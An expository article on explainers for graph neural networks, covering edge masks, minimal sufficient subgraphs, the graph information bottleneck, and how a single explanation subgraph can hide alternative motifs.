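# Lossy aggregation in graph neural network explainers: what one subgraph can lose and what several explanation factors can keep

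## What does an explainer for a graph neural network produce?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as atoms or bank accounts, joined by edges, such as chemical bonds or payments. Like most neural networks, a GNN returns a prediction without a reason that a person could check. An explainer marks the part of the input graph responsible for the prediction, usually one subgraph. In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) argued that a popular family of explainers loses information when producing that subgraph. They proposed combining several learned component explanations, or explanation factors, instead of relying on one.

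### How a GNN reaches a prediction

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. In a molecule, the features might record only the type of atom: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen, (0, 0, 1) for oxygen. The GNN then updates these lists over several layers by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbours from their current lists. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, for instance by adding them. Finally, an update function combines the aggregate with the node's own list to give a new list. A node's list after the last layer is its embedding.

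In a nitro group (NO₂), a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygens and to a carbon in the rest of the molecule. If each message is just the neighbour's features and the nitrogen adds the messages, the sum is (1, 0, 2), for one carbon and two oxygens. The carbon needs a second layer before its embedding reflects the oxygens, which are two bonds away. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that after k layers, a node's embedding captures the structure within k steps of that node.

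How a GNN uses its node embeddings depends on the task. In node classification, each node has its own label, and the GNN predicts it from that node's embedding. In graph classification, the whole graph has one label, so a readout function first pools all the node embeddings into a single vector by summing them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. GNNs also predict missing edges and continuous quantities. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that explainer research favours node and graph classification, although real applications routinely involve the other tasks too.

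A prediction for one node depends only on edges within reach of that node, so its explanation tends to form one connected piece. Ying and colleagues note that the explanation for a graph label need not be connected, because groups at opposite ends of a molecule can both contribute to the readout's pooled vector. For chemistry, they suggest keeping only the largest connected piece, which would discard one of two separate groups.

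### Explanations as edge masks

Huang and colleagues work with post-hoc, instance-level explanations. A post-hoc explainer starts from a trained GNN. An instance-level explainer explains one prediction at a time, whereas a model-level method describes the rules that the GNN follows across inputs. Given a trained GNN f and an input graph G, the explainer must find a subgraph G* that explains the prediction of f on G. It selects this subgraph with an edge mask, which has a 1 for each edge to keep and a 0 for each edge to drop. All the nodes and their features stay in place.

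A molecule with 30 bonds has 2³⁰ possible edge subsets, about a billion, so trying every mask is impractical. Explainers instead give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, gives each edge one adjustable number and maps it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The GNN, with its own parameters frozen, runs on the weighted graph, and gradient descent changes the mask to lower a loss. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the form that most implementations use:

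loss = cross-entropy + α × (sum of the mask values) + β × (average entropy of the mask values)

The cross-entropy is small when the GNN still gives a high probability to the class it originally predicted. The α term penalises large explanations. The β term pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, since the entropy of a value peaks at 0.5. After optimisation, a threshold removes the low values. A second mask selects node features. The optimisation starts afresh for every input graph.

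Such a mask shows evidence for the prediction and hides evidence against it. He, Rafiey and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-class GNN without the two penalties. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if more weight on it always raises the predicted class's score, and 0 if more weight always lowers it. The mask therefore groups edges that count against the prediction with edges that have no effect. Requiring each edge to always move the score in the same direction is a strong condition, but they found that it holds surprisingly often in practice.

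*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) replaced the separate optimisation for each graph with a small neural network that computes masks for all graphs. This method, PGExplainer, matters here because Huang and colleagues later combined several scoring networks of the same kind. For graph classification, PGExplainer trains its network as follows.

1. The frozen GNN runs on the complete graph. The explainer stores the prediction and the embedding of each node, which had 20 numbers in the original experiments.
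2. For each edge, the explainer joins the embeddings of the two end nodes into one list of 40 numbers.
3. A small network with one hidden layer turns this list into a single score, ω. The same network, with the same weights, scores every edge of every graph.
4. The explainer samples a weight for each edge. It draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and sets the weight to σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1.
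5. The GNN runs again, this time on the weighted graph.
6. The explainer computes the cross-entropy between the stored prediction and the new one, adds penalties on size and entropy like those of GNNExplainer, and takes a gradient step that changes only the small network. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat.

The score ω is a log-odds. As τ approaches zero, the sampled weight becomes 1 with probability σ(ω) and 0 otherwise, so an edge with ω = 2 belongs to the explanation with probability 0.88. At τ = 2, where Luo and colleagues end training, the weights are less extreme. For the same edge, ε = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.73 and ε = 0.1 gives 0.48. Because the formula is smooth in ω, gradients can pass through the sampling step, which they couldn't do if each weight were drawn directly as 0 or 1. In node classification, the small network also receives the embedding of the node being classified, since an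 edge may matter for one node's label but not for another's.

Once trained, PGExplainer needs no further optimisation to explain a new graph. Luo and colleagues report that it runs up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, though that figure excludes PGExplainer's training time and includes all of GNNExplainer's optimisation. PGExplainer scores every edge with the same network, and in graph classification the score depends only on the embeddings of the edge's two end nodes. Two edges whose end nodes have the same embeddings therefore always get the same score, whatever the rest of the graph contains.

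Both methods rank edges and produce a subgraph only after someone chooses a cutoff. Luo and colleagues kept the top K edges in their illustrations. On synthetic graphs they set K to the number of edges in the correct answer, which a user with a new graph would not know. On molecules they set it to 10. Huang and colleagues treat both training objectives as versions of the graph information bottleneck, a principle that seeks a subgraph carrying much information about the label and little about the rest of the graph.

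Many other explainers have followed. Nerini and colleagues ran eight of them on ten tasks, generated about two million explanations, and found that none was best in every case. He, Rafiey and colleagues also call the state of the art unclear, and note that plain gradients often do better than more elaborate methods.

### Self-interpretable networks

The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) divides the field into post-hoc explainers and self-explanatory models. It describes post-hoc explainers as working without access to the model's internal parameters. That description is too strict for the two methods above, since both need gradients that pass through the GNN. Self-explanatory models are self-interpretable GNNs, which choose a subgraph as part of making the prediction.

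*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a self-interpretable GNN. An encoder computes node embeddings, a small network scores each edge from the embeddings of its two end nodes, and the encoder runs again on the weighted graph to give the prediction. This design closely resembles PGExplainer, but the training differs. PGExplainer leaves the GNN unchanged and fits its masks to the GNN's own predictions, whereas a self-interpretable GNN trains the encoder, edge scorer and classifier together on the true labels.

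*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces GSAT, a standard example. GSAT keeps each edge at random with a learned probability and penalises probabilities that move away from a fixed prior. An edge gets a reliably high probability only if keeping it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

Miao and colleagues criticized post-hoc methods on two grounds. The first is that a GNN trained on complete graphs may misjudge a fragment, so its output on the fragment is a poor guide to whether the fragment contains the reason for a prediction. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) found in *MixupExplainer* that the embeddings of explanation subgraphs lay far from those of complete graphs, and that the GNN misclassified some of the subgraphs. The second is that post-hoc methods can overfit. On a set of molecules, PGExplainer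 selected good edges in its first five to ten epochs, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations much worse. A user who doesn't have the correct explanations can't reliably tell when to stop training.

Joint training at least partly removes the first mismatch, because the encoder trains on masked graphs. It does not help someone who must explain a GNN already in use, unless they can retrain or replace it. A network that predicts from its own subgraph may also exclude little of the original graph. In Tai and colleagues' experiments on molecules, a graph attention network, which has no penalty on explanation size, kept an average edge weight of 0.89, compared with 0.20 for SMGNN, which has such a penalty. Tai and colleagues also study why a self-interpretable GNN may produce a different explanation when it runs on its own explanation, although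 the changes fall mainly on unimportant edges.

### Test graphs and the AUC

To grade an explanation, researchers need graphs whose correct explanation they know or are willing to assume. That explanation is usually a motif, a small subgraph whose presence is relevant to the label. Four datasets matter most for the argument about lost information.

| Dataset | Task | Data | Motif that counts as the reason |
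|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | graph classification | 4,337 molecules, mutagenic or not | NO₂ and NH₂ groups |
| BA-2motifs | graph classification | random graphs of about 25 nodes, one motif in each | five-node "house" or five-node ring |
| BA-Community | node classification | one graph of 1,400 nodes in two communities | five-node "house" |
| Tree-Circles | node classification | one binary tree with 80 rings attached, 871 nodes in all | six-node ring |

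"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a model that grows a random graph by attaching new nodes preferentially to nodes that already have many edges. A house is a square with a triangle on top. In BA-Community, a node's label combines its community with its position (top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside every house), which makes eight labels. Ying and colleagues built this dataset and Tree-Circles, which they called Tree-Cycles. Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs, which has 800 graphs according to their text and 1,000 according to their table of statistics.

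The motifs in the synthetic graphs were planted, whereas those in MUTAG are assumed from chemistry. MUTAG's labels record whether a molecule causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, and the two founding papers disagree about the reason. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer marked a carbon ring along with the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. Luo and colleagues counted marking the ring as a fault, because carbon rings are common in both classes. Luo and colleagues graded explanations only on mutagenic molecules, since the others have no agreed motif. Their GNN classified 87% of the test molecules correctly, so it had not learned the chemistry perfectly. Nerini and colleagues object that even when motifs are planted, a model may rely on other patterns.

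Researchers usually grade an explainer by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that the explainer ranks a random motif edge above a random other edge. Suppose a graph has five edges, two of them in the motif. An explainer gives the motif edges scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the other edges 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a motif edge and another edge, the explainer misorders only the pair scored 0.6 and 0.7, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A tie counts as half, so an explainer that gives every edge the same score gets 0.5, the level of chance.

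Self-interpretable GNNs now score close to the maximum. The four that Tai and colleagues tested reached about 0.99 on BA-2motifs and between 0.92 and 0.99 on the mutagenicity molecules. These scores are not directly comparable with PGExplainer's, because each self-interpretable network explains its own predictions, while PGExplainer explains those of a separate GNN.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, and halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83. For the same reason, it can be fairly high even when the subgraph a user sees is poor. If the user keeps the top two edges, the explanation contains the edges scored 0.9 and 0.7 and misses half the motif.

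## What can be lost when an explanation is reduced to one subgraph?

A label often has several possible causes, such as the NO₂ and NH₂ groups in MUTAG. Huang and colleagues argue that PGExplainer and similar methods oversimplify such cases by treating the relation between motifs and labels as one-to-one. They trace the resulting errors to the locality of the explainers and to "lossy aggregation", which is a step in the GNN rather than the merging of several reasons into one subgraph. Their argument is easier to follow if we distinguish three kinds of loss.

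### Aggregation, locality and collapse

Aggregation loss happens inside the GNN, before any explainer runs. When a node aggregates its neighbours' messages, different neighbourhoods can produce the same result. If a node averages its neighbours' features, for instance, one carbon and one oxygen give the same average as two of each. An explainer that works from the embeddings can't recover the difference. Huang and colleagues call this lossy aggregation and note that it can spoil an explanation even when a graph has only one motif.

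Locality loss comes from the way an explainer scores edges. PGExplainer scores each edge from the embeddings of the two atoms it joins. For an edge in an NO₂ group, those embeddings carry no information about an NH₂ group too many bonds away, so PGExplainer can't use one group's presence in the explanation as a reason to leave out the other.

Collapse loss occurs at the last step, when several explanations are combined into one mask or subgraph. Suppose either of two groups would be enough for the label. A single subgraph can include both, which hides that either alone is enough, or include only one, which hides the other. The broader complaint about single-subgraph explanations is about this loss.

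A user who receives only one subgraph could still face collapse loss even if the GNN gave every neighbourhood its own embedding and the explainer took the whole graph into account. Collapse loss could also occur with the method that Huang and colleagues propose, which computes several masks but combines them into a single weighted average before selecting edges. They don't treat this as a shortcoming. In their view, the natural explanation for a graph with several motifs is one of the motifs present.

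### Two motifs and three classifiers

Suppose a graph G contains two motifs, A and B, that share no edges, and nothing else in G affects the prediction. One classifier gives the label 1 if the graph contains A, B, or both. Another gives the label 1 only if the graph contains both. A third returns a score, to which A contributes 2 and B contributes 1.

| Motifs present | "A or B" | "A and B" | Sum |
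|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An explainer that keeps only the edges of both motifs produces the same subgraph in all three cases. This union mask also passes an obvious check, because the classifiers return 1, 1 and 3 on the union alone, as they do on G. But a chemist who wants to modify the molecule needs the other rows of the table. Removing A leaves the "or" label at 1, changes the "and" label to 0, and lowers the score from 3 to 1. Changing the label to 0 requires removing both motifs under "or" but only one under "and".

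Mask values between 0 and 1 don't solve the problem. The "or" and "and" classifiers both treat A and B alike, so equal weights suit either one and don't distinguish them. For the sum, weights of 1 and 0.5 could reflect the two contributions, but a user might also read 0.5 as doubt about whether B belongs in the explanation. In practice, the weights may not track contributions. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022), which introduces a competing method, describes a test on synthetic graphs with six kinds of injected motif, some common and some rare. Neither GNNExplainer's average weight on each motif nor the single set of nodes returned by SubgraphX, another explainer, reflected the difference in importance.

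Showing the sum in one mask is even harder when the contributions have opposite signs. *MEGAN* (2022) reports that single-mask explainers often highlighted only one of two opposing motifs. Even a mask that covered both would not show which motif raised the output and which lowered it, so MEGAN uses a separate mask for each direction of influence. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) also allows for more than one motif, by defining an explanation as several connected subgraphs that share no nodes.

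Many explainers penalise larger subgraphs. In the "or" case, this penalty favours A alone over the union of A and B, because A gives the right label with fewer edges. The user then sees only A and can't tell whether the classifier ignores B.

A cutoff on the number of edges can have the same effect. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) identifies 25 molecules, in an older dataset of 188 also called MUTAG, where swapping two nitro groups leaves the graph unchanged. An example of such a structure is a benzene ring with a nitro group at each end. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based explainer, gave the two groups equal total weight, as their symmetry requires. Yet in 6 of the 25 molecules (24%), the top ten edges included exactly one of the groups, and the order in which the edges were stored determined which one. The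 sample is small, so the true rate is uncertain, with a reported interval of 11.5% to 43.4%.

In one molecule, GNNExplainer gave the two nitro groups total weights of about 3.5 and 1.2, although the GNN's output was identical for the two corresponding subgraphs.

Xu and colleagues suggest including every edge that the graph's symmetry makes equivalent to one already in the explanation. This added 0.43 edges per molecule on average and took about a tenth of a millisecond. The user then sees both nitro groups but still doesn't know whether one would have been enough, because the two groups are interchangeable whether the prediction requires both or just one.

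### Minimal sufficient subgraphs

Logic offers a precise way to express the relation that the union mask leaves out. A subgraph R is a minimal sufficient subgraph for the label of G if it meets three conditions:

1. R is part of G.
2. The classifier gives the same label to R, to G, and to every graph in between, meaning R plus any selection of the other parts of G.
3. No smaller part of R meets conditions 1 and 2.

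Such a subgraph is also called a prime implicant, a term from propositional logic. Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example "(x and y) or not z" in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*. This formula has two prime implicants, "x and y" and "not z", because either one makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take.

Running the classifier on R alone is not enough to check condition 2. For example, a molecule might have a toxic group A, a group C that neutralises A, and a group D that blocks C. The whole molecule is toxic, and so is A by itself. But A is not sufficient, because putting back C without D gives a harmless molecule. The minimal sufficient subgraph consists of A and D.

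Under the rule "A or B", the graph G has two minimal sufficient subgraphs, A and B. Every subgraph of G that contains A has the label 1, while a fragment of A alone has the label 0. The same holds for B. The union of A and B is sufficient but not minimal. Under the rule "A and B", the union is the only minimal sufficient subgraph.

For these two classifiers, the list contains all the information in the truth table. Adding parts to a graph never changes their label from 1 to 0, so a part of G has the label 1 exactly when it contains at least one subgraph on the list. For the sum, if "the same label" means a score of exactly 3, the only minimal sufficient subgraph is the union, just as for "and". To distinguish the sum from "and", a user also needs to know how much each motif contributes.

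The definition also explains why the nitro groups were a problem. Xu and colleagues proved that no rule can always return a single explanation that is both minimal and consistent with the graph's symmetry. If a symmetry swaps A and B, a rule under "or" has to choose one arbitrarily, give up minimality by returning the union, or return A and B as alternatives. Under "and", the rule can return the union, which is both minimal and symmetric.

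Every graph has at least one minimal sufficient subgraph, because the whole graph always meets condition 2. But the guarantee covers only deletions from that one graph. A stronger condition would require every graph that contains R to have the same label. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is often impossible. In text, "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative. Similarly, 14% of the molecules in MUTAG are contained whole in another molecule with the opposite label, so even the complete molecule fails the stronger condition. Weinbauer and colleagues found such cases in nine of the ten datasets they examined.

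### How the number of explanations can grow

If one subgraph hides alternatives, an obvious response is to list every minimal sufficient subgraph. The list can be far too long. Suppose the relevant parts of a graph form n separate pairs, and the classifier requires at least one part from each pair:

(P₁ or Q₁) and (P₂ or Q₂) and … and (Pₙ or Qₙ)

A minimal sufficient subgraph contains exactly one part from each pair. Two pairs give four such subgraphs: P₁ with P₂, P₁ with Q₂, Q₁ with P₂, and Q₁ with Q₂. In general, n pairs give 2ⁿ, so a graph with twenty pairs has only 40 relevant parts but more than a million minimal sufficient subgraphs.

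The rule itself stays short, since a user could read it as the n pairs and a note that each pair needs one member. An explainer could represent this well with one explanation factor per pair, as long as it keeps the factors separate and states how they combine. Merging them into one mask would just highlight all 2n parts.

Finding even one minimal sufficient subgraph can take a lot of computation, since checking condition 2 may require running the classifier on a huge number of graphs. Weinbauer and colleagues made an exhaustive search feasible by using small chemical reactions and considering only connected subgraphs that contained all the bonds that change. Experts then rated 179 explanations of a GNN's predictions. The explanations consistently contained the correct chemical reason, but often included unnecessary atoms and bonds. A subgraph is minimal with respect to the classifier, so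 a chemically irrelevant bond has to stay if removing it could change the network's prediction.

### What self-interpretable networks return

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked out when the subgraph from a self-interpretable GNN is a minimal sufficient one. They considered GSAT and other networks whose training penalises large or informative explanations. Such training aims at what they call a minimal explanation, the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as G when the classifier runs on it alone. Unlike the definition of a minimal sufficient subgraph, this one sets no condition on the graphs between the subgraph and G.

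The proof by Azzolin and colleagues assumes that the network always predicts correctly, that its classifier also labels subgraphs correctly, and that each edge weight takes one of only two values. The prediction error is then as low as possible, so only the penalty is left to minimise. In GSAT, an edge outside the explanation adds nothing to the penalty, while each edge in it adds λ log(1/r), where r is the prior probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore grows with the number of edges kept, so the loss is lowest exactly when the network returns a smallest subgraph with the right label. Azzolin and colleagues expect their findings to apply to many post-hoc explainers, since these have similar objectives.

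Real networks don't fully meet these assumptions. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a self-interpretable GNN can reach the lowest possible loss with subgraphs that reveal nothing about how it makes its predictions.

In the ideal case, if a graph gets its label because it contains some motif, every minimal explanation is also a minimal sufficient subgraph. Condition 2 holds because putting back other parts of the graph can't destroy a motif that is already there. Condition 3 holds because no smaller subgraph gets the label.

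However, a minimal sufficient subgraph is not always a minimal explanation. Suppose motif A has three edges and motif B has five. Under "or", both are minimal sufficient subgraphs, but only A is as small as possible. An ideally trained network therefore returns A whenever a graph contains both motifs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different type of network. A "subset-minimal" explanation stops being sufficient if it loses any feature, while a "cardinally minimal" one has the fewest features of any sufficient explanation. The theorem shows that the network returns a valid reason, but not whether there are others.

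Minimal explanations can be ambiguous when labels don't depend on a motif. Azzolin and colleagues compare two classifiers, one that checks whether a graph has any edge and one that checks whether every node has an edge. Both classify a triangle as positive, and for both, a single edge with its two end nodes is a minimal explanation because it satisfies either rule. The same happens on every graph where the two classifiers agree, so collecting more minimal explanations doesn't help tell them apart. Their minimal sufficient subgraphs do differ. For the "any edge" classifier, these are the triangle's three single edges. For the "every node" classifier, each has two edges, because with only one, putting back the third node without its edges would leave that node isolated.

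Motif tasks can be ambiguous in the same way. If motif A is smaller than motif B, the classifiers "A or B" and "A, whatever else is present" have the same minimal explanations wherever their labels agree. Their labels differ only on graphs that contain B but not A. Their lists of minimal sufficient subgraphs differ on any graph that contains both motifs, because B appears only on the list for "A or B".

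A minimal explanation can also fail a test of necessity, which checks whether damaging the explanation changes the label. When the rule is "A or B", deleting A does not change the label because B remains. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can pass this test only if it overlaps every minimal sufficient subgraph.

They nevertheless advise against training networks to find minimal sufficient subgraphs, which can be large and hard to compute. For the rule "every node has an edge", even one minimal sufficient subgraph grows with the graph. Instead, they add a second channel to the network, a simple rule that a person can read. In one of their synthetic tasks, which resembles "A and B", the label is positive if a graph contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. With both channels, their version of GSAT classified all the test graphs correctly. Accuracy fell to 60% without the rule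 and to 50% without the subgraph. The user gets two separate parts and evidence that the network needs both, whereas one subgraph covering the cycle and the red nodes would look the same if either were enough for a positive label.

### The case for one short subgraph

Many users may lose nothing they need. Someone who asks why a molecule failed a toxicity screen gets a full answer from A alone, because A is in the molecule and is enough for the label. B would add a second reason but wouldn't improve the first. One short subgraph is also quick to check, while a list of alternatives could run to thousands. Azzolin and colleagues consider subgraphs a desirable form of explanation for motif tasks. If a graph has only one minimal sufficient subgraph, as under "and", showing just that subgraph leaves out no alternatives.

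This defence is weaker when the user wants to change the outcome. If the rule is "or", a chemist who removes A to make a molecule safe will find that the GNN still predicts toxicity. When there are only two or three alternatives, showing them all would be easy and would prevent this mistake.

The case for returning one short subgraph is also weaker when the user wants to judge the GNN as a whole. Wang and Shen (2022) point out in *GNNInterpreter* that this means examining many instance-level explanations one by one, and they recommend model-level explanations instead. Explanations of other graphs may supply the missing reasons, since a graph that contains only motif B will reveal that B matters, but the data may not include such graphs. If B only ever occurs with a smaller motif A that is also sufficient for the prediction, an explainer that returns the smallest sufficient subgraph will never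 show B, however many predictions the user examines.

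## Does the training objective reward an explanation for keeping all the structure?

Computing several component explanations will reveal an alternative motif only if training does not penalise including it. Huang and colleagues analyse this training using the graph information bottleneck (GIB), which weighs how much an explanation reveals about the label against how much it reveals about the graph.

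### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an outcome, written H, measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone observes it. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all results. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

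Suppose motifs A and B occur independently in a graph, each with probability 0.3, and the label is 1 if the graph contains at least one of them. The label is 0 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so its entropy is almost exactly 1 bit.

The mutual information I(X, Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. If A is present, the label must be 1, so no uncertainty remains. If A is absent, which has probability 0.7, the label depends on B, and 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. Learning whether A is present therefore reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1.00 bits to an average of 0.62 bits, a reduction of 0.38 bits.

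The mutual information between X and Y is the same in both directions. Anything computed from X alone contains at most as much information about Y as X does, a rule called the data processing inequality.

### The graph information bottleneck

Huang and colleagues write the GIB objective for an explanation G′ of a graph G with label Y as follows:

minimise I(G, G′) − α × I(G′, Y), with an expected size of G′ of at most γ edges

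The first term is small when the explanation reveals little about which graph it came from. The second rewards information about the label, and α sets the weight of that reward. The limit γ applies to the average over all graphs, so a single explanation can exceed it. Since the entropy of the label is fixed, the objective is equivalent to minimising I(G, G′) + α × H(Y|G′), where H(Y|G′) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the explanation.

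Miao and colleagues prefer a limit on information to a limit on size, because chemical groups vary so much in size. They count both a single chlorine atom and a group with ten carbons among the groups that make a molecule insoluble. They also proved that the GIB can recover the right subgraph if that subgraph determines the label, apart from independent noise, and the label determines the subgraph. BA-2motifs meets both conditions, since one class always has the house and the other always has the ring. MUTAG doesn't, because a molecule labeled "mutagenic" could contain either NO₂ or NH₂. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when one subgraph can hide an alternative.

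### An explanation that only signals the label

Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues concerns tasks in which the label depends on the graph only through a function h(G), which has no more possible values than the label. Every task with a deterministic label qualifies, because h(G) can be the label itself. So does a task whose label is h(G) flipped by noise at a fixed rate. One task that doesn't qualify has two independent random bits and a label that copies the first bit with probability p and the second otherwise. No yes-or-no function of the two bits contains all their information about the label.

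For tasks that qualify, the theorem states that some optimal explanation depends on G only through h(G). Given h(G), it reveals nothing more about the graph. The proof starts from any optimal explanation G* and builds a replacement G′:

1. Compute h(G) and set the graph aside.
2. Draw G′ at random from the outputs that G* would give across all graphs with that value of h(G), with the same probabilities.

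G′ predicts the label as well as G* does, because the label depends only on h(G), and G′ and G* are related to h(G) in the same way. G′ also reveals no more about the graph:

I(G, G′) ≤ I(h(G), G′) = I(h(G), G*) ≤ I(G, G*)

The two inequalities follow from the data processing inequality. The equality holds because G′ and G* have the same probabilities for each value of h(G). Neither term of the objective is worse for G′, so G′ is also optimal.

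This problem was already known outside graph learning. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that when the input determines the label, a bare copy of the label is optimal for the general information bottleneck for every α greater than 1, in the notation above. If α is less than 1, a constant output is optimal, because the penalty for keeping information about the label exceeds the reward. They also trained a network with this objective on images of handwritten digits. Over a range of trade-offs, its compressed layer grouped the images into ten compact clusters, one per digit. Interesting solutions may also exist, but they do not score higher on the objective than a copy of the label.

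### The output need not be part of the graph

An edge mask can select only edges that the graph has. Huang and colleagues' formula for the objective doesn't include this requirement, and the replacement in the proof can violate it.

In the example with motifs A and B, suppose G* shows the motif that is present, or one chosen by a coin flip if both are. The replacement uses only the label, and outputs A or B with equal probability whenever the label is 1. In 41% of the graphs with label 1, it outputs a motif that the graph does not contain. For example, it could mark an NO₂ group in a molecule that has only NH₂.

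An edge mask can't produce such an output, so Theorem 1 shows a flaw in the objective as written but doesn't prove that an explainer restricted to masks has the same trivial solutions. Miao and colleagues do include this restriction in their version of the GIB.

### Real subgraphs can also be signals

Restricting explanations to subgraphs does not rule out signalling. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin et al., ICLR 2026) studies self-interpretable GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another part classifies it. The paper defines an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. The presence of these nodes in a graph therefore gives no information about its label. Yet the selecting part can predict the label from the whole graph and pass on the anchor node for that class, and the classifying part can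 learn which node stands for which class.

Their theorem states that this arrangement reaches the lowest possible loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs. It assumes that the graph determines the label, that the selector's scores take only two values, and that an explanation contains at least one node. The classification error is then zero. In GSAT and SMGNN, the penalty is also as low as possible, because no explanation can be smaller than one node.

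Their example uses graphs of randomly connected red and blue nodes, where the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The selector returns the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. A second network could swap the meanings of green and violet and be just as accurate.

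A signal can also consist of larger subgraphs. No single one has to occur in every graph, as long as each graph contains at least one subgraph assigned to its class and no subgraph is assigned to two classes. If the signalling subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the network's loss when it outputs them is no higher than when it outputs the true explanation. Miao and colleagues proved that the true subgraph is an optimum, but not that it is the only one, so this is consistent with their result.

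These theorems prove only that such solutions exist. To see whether such solutions arise in practice, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks with their usual losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. The networks included DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes and is not covered by the theorem.

| Graphs | Network | Test accuracy | What the explanations highlighted | Share that the new test rejected |
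|---|---|---|---|---|
| red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | green and violet nodes | 70.2% |
| handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | background pixels | 99.5% |
| handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | the digit | 2.4% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | single atoms, not chemical groups | 64.5% |
| sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | emotional words | 4.3% |
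| sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | the whole graph | 0.0% |

The outcome depends on the network, the data and what the selector can compute, and a user can't control it directly. An isolated green node receives no messages from neighbours, so its embedding would normally contain no information about the red and blue nodes. The networks in these experiments add a summary of the whole graph at every layer, so the green node's embedding can contain that information.

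The last column of the table refers to a new metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It checks the sufficiency condition for minimal sufficient subgraphs by adding different selections of the graph's other parts to the explanation and taking the largest change in the prediction. There are usually too many selections to try them all, so EST samples a fixed number.

The green node shows why the selections matter. A graph with only that node has no more blue nodes than red ones, so the network still returns the label 0, and a test that keeps only the explanation detects no problem. Adding back some blue nodes without the red ones changes the label to 1, which shows that the prediction depends on more than the green node.

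EST may reject a sound explanation if the sampled graphs look unlike any the network trained on. It also can't detect superfluous parts, so GSAT's explanations of the sentences passed by containing everything. It can't detect a missing alternative either. If the rule is "A or B", an explanation that shows only A passes because A is sufficient.

### Feeding the explanation back through the GNN

To prevent signalling, Huang and colleagues adopt a modified objective, in which f is the GNN under study and f(G′) its prediction on the explanation alone:

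minimise I(G, G′) + α × cross-entropy between Y and f(G′)

The original objective rewards an explanation if any method could infer the label from it. The modified objective requires that this particular GNN can infer the label. That rules out most private codes, because a frozen GNN that has learned to count red and blue nodes won't start to treat a violet node as a signal for "more blue". But the classifying part of a self-interpretable network can learn such a code during joint training.

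The modified objective does not by itself avoid the problem in Theorem 1, although Huang and colleagues write that it does. The cross-entropy depends only on how the explanation and the label vary together, and the replacement in the proof leaves that relation unchanged. If the GNN classifies an isolated NO₂ group as mutagenic, showing that group for a molecule that has only NH₂ still gives the right prediction. The proof therefore also works for the modified objective, unless G′ must also be part of G. This weakness is in the theory rather than the software, because explainers that use masks meet both requirements.

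GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used a cross-entropy of this kind. Huang and colleagues see it as a correction, but note that earlier work justified it as an approximation that is easier to compute. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an approximation that gets worse when the GNN misjudges fragments. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) raises the same objection.

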